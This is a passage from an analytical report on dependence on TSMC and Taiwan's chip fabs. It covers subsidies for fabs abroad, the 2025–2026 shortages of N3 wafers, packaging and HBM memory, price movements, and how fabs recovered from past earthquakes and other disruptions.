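The government's stake in Intel is the only large American measure aimed mainly at reducing dependence on TSMC. A fab that TSMC builds in Arizona reduces dependence on Taiwan but not on the company. The stake helped Intel survive, but it also removed a condition that had put pressure on Intel to find customers. The Commerce Department has since used equity more widely. In July 2026 it made minority stakes a condition of CHIPS research awards (NIST, 2026).

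### Japan and Europe

Japan paid a larger share of the cost than the United States did and got its first TSMC fab faster. The government promised up to ¥476 billion, about 40% of the cost, for a fab in Kumamoto. Construction began in April 2022 and volume production began at the end of 2024, so the fab took about a year less than TSMC's first in Arizona. This comparison overstates Japan's advantage, because the Kumamoto fab uses much older nodes, mainly for image sensors and cars.

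The second Kumamoto fab will be a better test of the effect of subsidies. Japan promised up to ¥732 billion for it when TSMC still planned to use an older node there. In early 2026 TSMC switched the plan to N3. The subsidy helped bring the fab to Japan, but rising demand for AI chips is a more likely reason for the switch. Japan has also committed more than ¥1.7 trillion to Rapidus.

Germany is paying €5 billion, about half the cost, for a TSMC joint venture in Dresden that should start making older-node chips for cars and industry in 2027. Germany also promised Intel about €10 billion for two leading-edge fabs in Magdeburg, but Intel postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in 2025. The European Union aims to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but its auditors expect it to reach about 12%.

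Japan and Germany found it easier to attract fabs that serve nearby customers, such as Sony in Japan and the German carmakers. The biggest customers for leading-edge chips are American, which puts other governments at a disadvantage that money alone may not overcome.

### TSMC in Arizona

| Announcement | Addition to the plan | Total planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | first fab | $12 billion |
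| December 2022 | second fab | $40 billion |
| April 2024 | third fab | $65 billion |
| March 2025 | three fabs, two packaging plants, research centre | $165 billion |
| July 2026 | at least four more plants | $265 billion |

TSMC planned to start production in Arizona in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers, but the first fab began volume production in late 2024. The second fab was due in 2026, and in 2024 TSMC delayed it to 2027 or 2028, according to techyes. It has since brought the date forward to the third quarter of 2027. By then, TSMC will have been making N3 chips in Taiwan for almost five years.

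TSMC's first Arizona fab has done better than many people expected. Its yield almost matches Taiwan's, so an American workforce can evidently run an advanced process well. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion in 2024, but the fab was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

So far the fab's output is less useful for AI than the publicity suggests. Apple says the fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, according to GeekRadar. If most are about the size of a phone processor, they take up roughly 15,000 wafers a month, compared with the 20,000 TSMC originally planned for the site. AI accelerators have to share the remaining capacity with AMD's server processors, which are also made there.

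Foreign fabs still reduce TSMC's profitability. TSMC first expected them to lower its 2025 gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points, then cut the estimate to 1 to 2 points, according to its October 2025 remarks on Stock Alarm. It expects a reduction of close to 2 points in 2026, which will later grow to 3 to 4 points because more American fabs will start up, according to 张.

At TSMC's expected 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 2 points are worth $3.5 billion, and 3 to 4 points are worth between $5.3 billion and $7 billion. One year at 3 to 4 points would cost TSMC about as much as its entire CHIPS Act grant. Some of the cost is temporary, because new fabs have expenses before they have sales. These amounts also cover fabs outside the United States.

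Subsidies may offset much of the extra cost. Suppose a $20 billion fab would cost $6 billion a year to run in Taiwan, including depreciation, and $1.5 billion (25%) more in Arizona. If the whole investment qualified for the 35% tax credit, the resulting $7 billion would cover the difference for almost five years.

TSMC is now also seeking local help in Texas, where it has told officials that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor for a proposed $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Any company that applies for a tax break has a reason to call it decisive. The fab would start making 2-nanometre or more advanced chips in 2031, according to Downing's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031* (2026). That is more than five years after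 TSMC began making N2 chips in Taiwan.

### Packaging still happens in Taiwan

In October 2025 Huang visited Phoenix to celebrate Nvidia's first AI chip from an American TSMC fab. The chip still had to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging. This was still the normal route in December 2026, when Mint reported that TSMC did all of its advanced packaging in Asia. If Taiwan were cut off, the Arizona fab could keep making processors for accelerators, but someone else would have to package them.

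TSMC began early construction work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. It has not announced when the plant will open or which products it will handle, according to GeekRadar. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, is building its own plant near Phoenix and aims to start production in early 2028. Most accelerators with Arizona processors will therefore probably depend on Taiwan for packaging until at least 2028, and the first Arizona plants may not have enough capacity for all of them.

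Intel could provide an alternative sooner, because it already has advanced packaging in the United States. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing method, according to TSMC. But customers have to design their products for Intel's method in advance, so they couldn't switch a finished CoWoS design to Intel in the first weeks of a cut-off.

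### Taiwan's limits on its newest technology

Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its best technology in Taiwan. Mickle describes an unofficial rule that TSMC must introduce its most advanced processes there first. The government also reviews large foreign investments, and it lists advanced chipmaking among the technologies whose trade secrets have special legal protection.

Officials long described the limit as "N-1", meaning that foreign fabs had to stay at least one generation behind. In late 2025 they began to describe it as "N-2", or two generations. Whether TSMC's plan for Arizona complies with N-2 depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to make N2 chips there by the end of the decade, and it will start making A14 chips in Taiwan in 2028. Wei said in the July call that A14 is a full node ahead of N2. By that count, N2 would be only one generation behind, and a strict N-2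 rule would keep it out of Arizona until A14's successor was in production. The plan complies if officials count A16, an improved version of N2, as a separate generation.

The rule has probably changed little so far. TSMC prefers to start a new node near its researchers anyway, and the American fabs have been further behind than the rule requires. Accelerators also tend not to use the newest node. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a process similar to the one in the first Arizona fab, and the next generation uses N3. The rule would matter more if accelerator designers adopted new nodes as quickly as phone makers do.

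### Policy or customer demand?

TSMC attributes its foreign expansion mainly to customers. In October 2026 it said that most of its large customers are in the United States and want local capacity, and that the US government had also helped, according to 张. When it announced the July investment, Wei thanked both the Trump administration and TSMC's American customers, according to ExecutiveGov. Politicians have a reason to overstate the government's role, because they want credit for new fabs, and TSMC has a reason to understate it, because it doesn't want shareholders or Taiwanese voters to think that it gave in to pressure.

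Policy also created some of the customer demand. If Nvidia ordered more Arizona chips because Huang feared tariffs, TSMC can truthfully say that it is building for a customer, even though government policy prompted the order.

The dates help to separate the effects of policy and demand. TSMC announced the first Arizona fab in 2020, before the AI boom, when the Trump administration was pressing it to build in the United States. No commercial reason seems strong enough to explain that decision. The March 2025 pledge was probably also a response to policy, since it came within weeks of Lutnick's ultimatum. Demand better explains TSMC's decision to open the second fab earlier, because customers were short of N3 wafers everywhere. The July 2026 pledge could have either cause, and it is weak evidence for both because the fabs have no firm dates.

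Demand probably explains most of the growth in the number of fabs, and policy explains why some are in Arizona. Without American pressure, TSMC would probably have built more of them in Taiwan, where they are cheaper to run. It might still have moved a few abroad as land and electricity became scarce. In January 2026, management said its first concern about electricity was Taiwan's power supply, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

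### Are the subsidies worth the money?

The case for subsidies is that a fab outside Taiwan protects many people who would never pay for it voluntarily. Suppose $7 billion of public money brings one extra fab to the United States, and there is a 10% chance that Taiwan's chip supply is cut off during the fab's useful life. The subsidy is worthwhile if the fab would save the country more than $70 billion in a cut-off.

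A fab that processes 30,000 wafers a month could plausibly do so. If half of the sixty large chips on each wafer work, the fab makes 900,000 working chips a month, enough for 450,000 accelerators with two processors each. At $30,000 per accelerator, sales would pass $70 billion in less than six months, and prices in a cut-off would probably be much higher. But this assumes that someone outside Taiwan can supply the memory and packaging, without which no accelerators could be made.

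The calculation also changes if TSMC would have built the fab anyway. If there is an even chance of that, the government's $7 billion buys half a fab on average, and the fab has to save $140 billion. This is a serious objection when the recipient has a gross margin of 66% and more orders than it can fill. A subsidy for Samsung or Intel is more likely to change what they build, and it would reduce the dependence on one company. But their experience with the CHIPS Act shows that the money can easily go to fabs without customers.

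Even with more TSMC fabs in Arizona, American companies still depend on TSMC's engineers and research, which are mostly in Taiwan. If the Arizona fabs were cut off from Taiwan, they could probably keep running their existing processes but would struggle to introduce new ones. The Taiwanese government's cooperation also matters, and the Stimson Center argues that Washington's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States.

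Subsidies are also slow. The United States is on track to spend $200 billion on chip plants through 2030 and increase its capacity by half. But other countries are building too, so its share of world chip production would still be only about 10%, about the same as in 2020, according to estimates from the industry association SEMI that Mickle reports. That share covers all chips, and the American share of advanced production should grow more. A country that wants protection before 2030 would probably get more for its money from a packaging plant than from another fab, because it costs much less and would make the wafers from Arizona usable if Taiwan were cut off.

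## The shortage of 2025 and 2026: which parts ran short and what happened to prices

AI companies could not get enough chips from Taiwan's existing fabs. In November 2025 Wei said that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand* (2025). Eight months later, analysts assumed a gap of only 30 to 50%. Both figures compare supply with customers' plans, which together exceed what customers will buy. The supply that AI chips used and the prices people paid are better evidence of the shortage.

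### Two estimates of AI's share

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon sold or put into stock, then uses the size and yield of each chip to work out how many wafers and how much packaging and HBM the chips required. It divides each result by total supply to get the chips' share. It estimates total wafer supply by dividing TSMC's revenue at each node by an estimated price per wafer and adding about a ninth for other manufacturers.

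In the first version of this estimate, the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12% of wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a later version, with about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM and 10% of wafers. Their share of wafers fell because Epoch AI raised its estimate of total output from 3.2–3.5 million wafers to about 3.8 million, while its estimate of the designers' use stayed at around 400,000.

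Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated much higher shares in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, using the foundry and accelerator models of the research firm SemiAnalysis. They expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | 2026 and 2027 (forecasts) |
| Chips counted as AI | accelerators from four designers | accelerators, plus processors and networking chips for AI servers |
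| Wafers counted | N3 and N5 families, all manufacturers | N3 family, TSMC |
| AI's share | 10–12% | just under 60%, then 86% |

The two firms' supply estimates are fairly close. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 1.28 million N3 wafers in 2025, only 8% more than SemiAnalysis's estimate. Their estimates of AI's share differ mainly because of the choice of nodes and how quickly accelerators moved to N3.

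In 2025 most accelerators, including Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations, still used the N5 family. AI's share of N3 alone was probably even smaller that year, since Epoch AI thinks Apple used more N3 wafers than all four AI designers combined. Then Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newer TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 arrived on N3 at about the same time. N3 rose from 25% of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while N5 fell from 36% to 28%, according to 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (2026).

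Expressing both estimates as shares of combined N3 and N5 output allows a rough comparison. At the capacities reported for the start and end of the year, TSMC would make about 1.8 million N3 wafers in 2026, and AI would use a little over a million of them. If N5 output and AI's use of it stayed at about their 2025 levels, AI would use around 35% of the two nodes' combined output. The different denominators therefore explain about half of the gap between 10% and 60%. The rest reflects real growth and SemiAnalysis's wider definition of AI chips.

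The 86% forecast for 2027 covers only N3, which phone makers are leaving to AI as they move to N2. Capacity in mid-2027 is expected to be 210,000 N3 wafers and 110,000 N2 wafers a month, so AI would have about 56% of the leading edge if it used no N2. Its share would be higher in practice, because AMD's next accelerator includes N2 chips.

Although AI used 10% of wafers, TSMC already described capacity for AI as very tight in both wafers and packaging in October 2025, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). AI companies could still get more wafers by displacing other customers. They couldn't do this with HBM, because they already took nearly all of it and could grow only as fast as the memory makers did.

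### How the tightest part kept changing

Epoch AI's quarterly figures show packaging easing while memory tightened.

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q3 2025 | 86% | 92% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later. Meanwhile, each accelerator needed more memory. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the B300, which made up most of the company's unit sales by late 2025, has 288. Part of the rise in the HBM column occurred because Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024 and then largely lost access to it under US export controls. The last HBM figure is less certain than the others because it depends on guesses about Nvidia's inventory.

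By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered N3 wafers one of the tightest constraints, with memory next, and thought the packaging shortage was easing. TSMC had run out of clean-room space for new N3 machines. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its N3 lines at over 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of the year, partly by sending some process steps to other fabs. Other companies could take on packaging work. TSMC had previously passed CoWoS work to companies such as ASE and Amkor, and Google and Amazon were starting to adopt Intel's competing method, EMIB.

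On TSMC's July call, Wei said that packaging was limiting customers' growth and that the packaging shortage was bigger than the wafer shortage. He had a commercial reason to welcome Intel's help with packaging, since every extra package lets TSMC sell more wafers, but that reason exists only if packaging was in fact holding customers back.

The two accounts can both be right. Chiam and colleagues argued that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its N3 wafers could fill, and TSMC's expansion plans are consistent with this. Estimates for the end of 2026 put CoWoS capacity at 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, about 43% more than a year earlier, and N3 capacity was growing at almost the same rate. But phone processors don't need CoWoS, so when TSMC moves wafers from phones to accelerators, it eases the wafer shortage and makes the packaging shortage worse. TSMC's existing fabs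 also produced more wafers in 2026 than it had forecast, and many of those would have needed packaging too.

Packages are also getting larger. TSMC measures them in multiples of the area a lithography machine can expose at once, 26 by 33 millimetres. According to 周, TSMC makes packages 5.5 times this area with a yield above 98%, and plans to make ones 14 times this area in 2028. Even with no waste at the edges, a 300-millimetre wafer fits fewer than 15 of the current packages and fewer than 6 of the planned ones, so CoWoS capacity must grow quickly just to package the same number of accelerators.

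Wei said in July that test machines had also become scarce because some products needed so much testing. Power-management chips for data centres, which fabs make on decades-old nodes, ran short too.

In October TSMC promised enough CoWoS packaging capacity to meet demand, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its CEO, Wei, also hinted that TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's packaging and couldn't get enough of it, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers If Intel’s Advanced Packaging*. That offer suggests TSMC had packaging capacity to spare, so the bottleneck had probably eased since July. Wei still called the overall gap between AI supply and demand large, according to 郑.

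Memory was the more worrying part by then. Nvidia was reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra accelerator (IT之家, *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*, 2026). Each accelerator would have a third less memory, but the same supply of memory chips could equip 50% more accelerators. The shorter stacks would cost 10 to 20% more per unit of memory in 2027, because each stack needs its own base die however many layers it has. Nvidia would have little reason to accept less memory per accelerator at a higher unit cost unless it expected to have too little memory for its processors.

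### Who gets the wafers

TSMC allocates its wafers among customers instead of auctioning them, and keeps prices well below what the keenest buyers would pay. Wei says it doesn't favour anyone, but Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and think AI customers have clear priority over consumer electronics. Accelerators are large, expensive chips that also bring packaging work, and most of TSMC's growth comes from them.

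Ordering early also helps customers secure capacity. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 podcast interview that Nvidia had offered orders it could not cancel, and possibly deposits, well before Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for much more capacity in late 2025, he said, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could perhaps find another 5 to 10% for 2026. Patel called this a narrative pieced together from supply-chain data, so the details may be wrong. If the outline is right, TSMC rewards binding commitments that shift risk from the foundry to the customer.

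Accelerators do not always get priority, either. Patel said TSMC was keener to give Amazon wafers for its Graviton server processor than for its Trainium accelerator, because TSMC expected steadier demand for ordinary processors. In July Wei said TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of different types of chip. An accelerator is of little use without a processor to run its server.

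Phones were the most obvious source of extra wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that phone chips would use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, close to a quarter of the total. Phone companies had ordered chips expecting sales to grow slightly, but expensive memory was pushing up the price of phones, and there were signs that sales would fall by more than 10%. Some phone companies could also move to N2, where AI demand was still small.

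Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell slightly, from 22% in the second quarter to 21% in the third. Phone revenue rose by 10% between those quarters, according to Market Business News, but sales of high-performance computing chips, which include accelerators, rose by 22%.

### Why a wafer makes only six Rubins

Chiam and colleagues estimated how many accelerators TSMC could make with wafers taken from phones.

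| Share of phone wafers moved | N3 wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

Dividing the GPUs by the wafers gives 4.6 Rubins per wafer in the first row and 6.4 in the second. The difference is probably rounding, since a true value a little above 6 fits both. But 6 still looks surprisingly low. A wafer has room for about sixty of the largest chips and a Rubin uses two, so a yield of 50% would give 15 Rubins per wafer.

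The most likely explanation is that the estimate includes other chips in a Rubin system. Its Vera processor, the switches that connect its GPUs and some of its optical networking chips are also made on N3. If these took up as much wafer area as the GPUs, each Rubin would need the area of four large chips. A wafer would then hold 15 sets, and a yield of 40 to 50% would leave 6 or 7 working sets.

Patel's estimate for a whole data centre is consistent with this. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin capacity takes about 55,000 N3 wafers. If each Rubin uses 3 kilowatts, including its share of the other equipment and cooling, a gigawatt can power about 330,000 of them, or 6 per wafer. Both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The estimate for Google's TPU v7 works out at about 14 per wafer, perhaps because those systems need less N3 silicon around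 each accelerator.

Moving a quarter of phone wafers would therefore provide enough N3 silicon for about two gigawatts of data centres, but not the memory they need. Patel estimates that a gigawatt requires 170,000 memory wafers, three times the number of N3 wafers.

### The memory shortage

HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for the same production lines. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the newest generation, HBM4, could take nearly four times as much. Vertical connections and a much wider data interface take up space on each HBM chip. Stacking also causes losses, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer had a 98% chance of success, 85% of 8-layer stacks would work but only 78% of 12-layer ones.

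The effect on other memory users is large. Suppose a company has 100 wafers, and each can hold three units of ordinary DRAM or one unit of HBM. If it moves ten wafers to HBM, it gains 10 units of HBM and loses 30 units of ordinary DRAM. Its total output falls from 300 units to 280, even though all its machines are still running.

The same ratio limits how much AI companies gain when people buy fewer phones and computers. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free 7% of the world's DRAM, which in bits equals nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But a wafer switched from ordinary memory to HBM yields only a third as many bits, so the gain would be closer to a quarter of HBM demand. They expected a smaller fall of 10 to 15%, which the memory makers had probably already included in their plans.

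Rising prices for ordinary memory also gave memory makers less reason to prefer HBM. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, the generation then in use, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the standard memory in servers, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). HBM also takes three times the wafer area, so at four times the price, a wafer of HBM brought in a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. A one-third rise in the price of ordinary memory would remove this advantage, and prices rose by more than that in the last quarter of 2025 alone. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought customers would have to pay more than their contract price to get extra HBM.

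Consumers had the weakest position. UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) reported that TrendForce expected memory makers to keep shifting production to server memory in the last quarter of 2026. Phone production was shrinking, but memory for phones stayed scarce because suppliers were also reducing its allocation.

### Prices from the wafer to the rental hour

Prices rose much less at TSMC than elsewhere in the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that an N3 wafer cost about $20,000 in 2025 (range $17,000 to $22,000). In June 2026 TechNode reported, citing unnamed industry sources, that TSMC planned to raise N3 prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. Wei said in July that customers couldn't survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase, and that TSMC wanted them to succeed.

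Memory prices rose far more. The figures below are from TrendForce, as reported by Evertiq in *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), by IT之家, and by UDN in *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026).

| Quarter | Change in DRAM contract prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% (ordinary DRAM) |
| Q1 2026 (forecast) | +90–95% (ordinary DRAM) |
| Q2 2026 | about +80% |
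| Q3 2026 | about +40% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% (ordinary DRAM) |

Compounding the first four rows gives a sevenfold price increase in a year, which overstates the increase for the average buyer. The industry's DRAM revenue rose 4.7-fold, from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $192.6 billion a year later, and the average price can't have risen by more than that unless makers shipped less memory. The sevenfold figure is too high because HBM contract prices changed more slowly, one of the four increases was only a forecast, and long-term agreements capped some prices. By the fourth quarter, these caps covered almost half of all purchases. TrendForce expected prices including HBM to rise 15 to 20% that quarter, so HBM was probably starting to catch up.

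TSMC's revenue rose by 41% over the same year. Both industries had more orders than they could fill, but the memory makers responded mainly by raising prices, while TSMC kept its customers waiting.

Purchase prices for accelerators are harder to follow because large customers negotiate them privately. Manufacturing costs are a poor guide to these prices. Epoch AI estimates that the components of an H200, an Nvidia accelerator from 2024, cost only $3,480. Hourly rental prices are public and change quickly, but measures of them differ widely.

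| Date in 2026 | Measure | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Early August | Silicon Data | close to $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| From 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Mid-October | index of actual deals | $2.74 | – |
| Mid-October | median advertised price | $3.53 | – |
| 28 November | implied price | – | $9.52 |

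The prices people paid suggest that H100 rents rose by about 40%. Comparing January's $2 with the $4.50 at Nebius, a company that rents out accelerators, would make it seem that they had more than doubled. The Silicon Data figures come from *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) and the Nebius figures from Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). Both mid-October prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last price comes from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

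Data from the firm Ornn, which the investment company Andreessen Horowitz published in October, also show rents rising, but reports differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported increases since January of 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 54%, 111% and 143%. The latter also reported that rents for the H100 and B200 first fell to about 23% below their January level and recovered only from April or May. Chiam and colleagues had described rising rents for Hopper chips in March, so the timing also differs between sources.

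According to both accounts, H200 rents rose far more than H100 rents. The two accelerators use the same processor, and the H200's main advantage is that it has 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80. Customers seem to have been paying for the extra memory, as one would expect if they were running large models for many users.

Most AI companies don't pay these hourly rents. Patel said over 98% of the capacity at CoreWeave, a large specialist cloud company, was under contracts of more than three years. A lab that signed in 2024 still pays 2024 prices, while a start-up that needs a few hundred accelerators next week pays the full increase. Hourly rents therefore reflect the cost of additional computing power and overstate the rise in the average cost.

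### What a 15% wafer price rise would add

A hypothetical accelerator sells for $30,000 and contains two large N3 chips. If a $20,000 wafer yields 15 working pairs, the chips cost about $1,333 per accelerator. A 15% increase in the wafer price would add $200, or 0.7% of the selling price.

The effect on the cost of a complete data centre is even smaller. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion. Its 55,000 N3 wafers cost $1.1 billion, so a 15% price increase adds $165 million, or 0.3% of the total.

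With $50 billion of investment for every 55,000 wafers, each wafer supports about $900,000 of spending on buildings, power equipment, memory and everything else. If TSMC delivers 1,000 wafers too few, the customer saves $20 million but can't complete about $900 million worth of data centre. It would pay several times the normal price for those wafers. Losing TSMC's output would therefore cost far more than the price of the wafers.

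Memory prices affect the cost of an accelerator more than wafer prices do. According to Epoch AI, the four designers' components cost $52.1 billion in 2025, including $7.0 billion for wafers and $31.5 billion for HBM. A 15% rise in wafer prices would have increased the total by 2%, while a doubling of HBM prices would have increased it by 60%.

### How a sudden loss of supply would differ

The shortage is evidence of who loses out when parts run short. Phone and computer buyers lost out to data centres, and customers without early commitments lost out to those who had them. Companies also found ways to get more from scarce parts, such as renting older GPUs or using less memory per accelerator. A company that lost some of its supply would probably try the same things.

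But several of these remedies would be unavailable in a cut-off. AI companies could take wafers from phone makers because TSMC makes both kinds of chip in the same Taiwanese fabs, so a stoppage there would end the supply of both. The extra output that TSMC found in 2026 by running its lines harder and converting N5 machines also came mostly from Taiwan. And the shortage developed over many months, which gave companies time to redesign products and try out Intel's packaging.

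HBM prices and GPU rents rose together in 2026 because demand for complete accelerators was growing. If Taiwan's fabs stopped, the two might move in opposite directions. SK Hynix and Samsung could go on making memory in South Korea, but there would be few new processors to attach it to. Demand for ordinary memory would fall too, since new phones and servers also need chips from TSMC. GPU rents would probably rise sharply while memory makers struggled to sell their output, at least until they cut production.

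The shortage doesn't reveal how far rents would rise, either. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers cut their use when the price goes up. With a constant elasticity *ε*, the quantity buyers want is proportional to *P*^(−*ε*), where *P* is the price. The 40% rise in H100 rents is consistent with very different values of *ε*, because nobody knows how much demand grew. If the supply for rent was fixed, the possibilities include these:

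| Elasticity | Growth in demand that would raise rents by 40% | Rise in rents if a third of supply were missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 125% |
| 1 | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 96% | 22% |

Data centres were adding newer accelerators all year, so supply wasn't fixed and demand must have grown by more than the middle column suggests. Narrowing the range would require a case in which supply fell while demand stayed the same.

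## Past interruptions: earthquakes, drought, fires and lost supplies

Accidents have cut the supply of chips many times while demand stayed about the same. Most removed only a small share of the world's output, for days or weeks, so they are better evidence of how quickly a fab can restart than of how prices respond to lost supply.

### Why a short stop is expensive

On 15 June 2019 the power failed for 13 minutes at Yokkaichi in Japan, where Toshiba's former memory business and Western Digital make flash memory. Output took about a month to return to normal.

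The losses are so large partly because a fab is always full of unfinished wafers. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes four months to process each one holds about 120,000, and many of these are at a step where a delay would damage them. A wafer left too long in an etching bath loses material it should keep, and a freshly cleaned surface reacts with the air if the next layer isn't added within hours. If the fab has to scrap a tenth of its wafers, it loses 12,000, or 12 days of output, even if every machine restarts immediately. Scrapping all of them would mean delivering no finished wafers for four months.

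Restarting the machines also takes time. A lithography machine has to place each layer within a few nanometres of the one below, so engineers must realign it after strong shaking even if nothing broke. They also have to pump out vacuum chambers, check them for leaks and run test wafers before resuming production. Specialists from the toolmakers do some of this work and bring spare parts.

A fab also uses a constant flow of clean air, very pure water, gases and chemicals, and its emergency generators can't power production. TSMC (1999) reports that during the Taiwan earthquake of September 1999, standby power only let it shut down its equipment in an orderly way. At neighbouring UMC, backup power kept the clean rooms clean and at the right temperature, which saved most of the wafers.

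The table puts the main cases in a common form. A dash means that there is no reliable public figure.

| Event | Production stopped for | Full output after | Wafers scrapped | Cost | Effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake and power cut, Taiwan, 1999 | about 4 days (TSMC) | about 10 days (UMC) | under 10% of those in process (UMC) | NT$1.27 billion of revenue (UMC group) | memory jumped, then fell by more than half |
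| Faulty chemical, TSMC, 2019 | no stop | – | tens of thousands, by press reports | $550 million of one quarter's revenue | none visible |
| Texas freeze, Samsung, 2021 | several weeks | about 6 weeks | about 71,000 affected | 300–400 billion won | worsened a shortage |
| Fire, Renesas, 2021 | 29 days | 97 days | – | about ¥17 billion of sales a month | worsened a shortage |
| Drought, Taiwan, 2021 | no stop | – | none reported | trucks and water saving | none visible |
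| Earthquake, TSMC, 2024 | under a day for most machines | 3 days | – | NT$3 billion | brief pause in memory quotes |
| Earthquake, TSMC, 2025 | – | – | – | NT$5.3 billion | none visible |

### Earthquakes

The 1999 earthquake had a magnitude of about 7.6 and killed more than 2,400 people, but it did little damage to the fabs in Hsinchu, which stopped because the grid failed. TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth, according to Semiconductor Digest. Its output was 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth.

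*Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999), a collection of UMC's daily notices, describes a similar recovery. The main breakages were quartz furnace tubes, and UMC set aside NT$300 million for these and other materials. The government chose to restore power to the public before the factories. UMC said it would have struggled to return to full production so soon without its equipment and material suppliers.

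Memory prices moved far more than output did. A common chip sold for close to $20 in early October, about 20% below its September peak, and for about $10 by the end of the month, according to The Register's *October DRAM price round-up* (1999). The peak was therefore around $25. A memory distributor blamed panic and brokers for the rise, and many buyers ended up with stock they didn't need. Contract prices were about $12 in early November, so large customers probably never paid close to the peak price.

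The memory market was also already tight before the earthquake. About a quarter of small computer builders surveyed the month before reported moderate to severe trouble getting memory, according to CRN's *Taiwan In Turmoil*. The price spike therefore mostly reflects buyers' fear of losing supply, and can't be used to estimate how much they would pay for a given loss.

Dell warned investors that memory prices would hurt its quarterly results (Moore 1999, *Dell 3Q to feel pinch*). Dell built computers to order and kept few parts in stock. *Financial performance of supply chains after disruptions* examined the shares of four computer makers after the earthquake and found that investors expected this approach to be less profitable when component prices jumped. The sample is very small, but the mechanism is plausible, since a company without stock has to buy parts while prices are high.

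The fabs were much better prepared by April 2024, when a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck off Taiwan's east coast. TSMC had over 70% of its machines running again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day, according to its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The earthquake did not cut the power or damage any EUV machines. TSMC expected it to reduce gross margin by half a percentage point that quarter, less than the 0.7 to 0.8 points it expected to lose to a rise in electricity prices.

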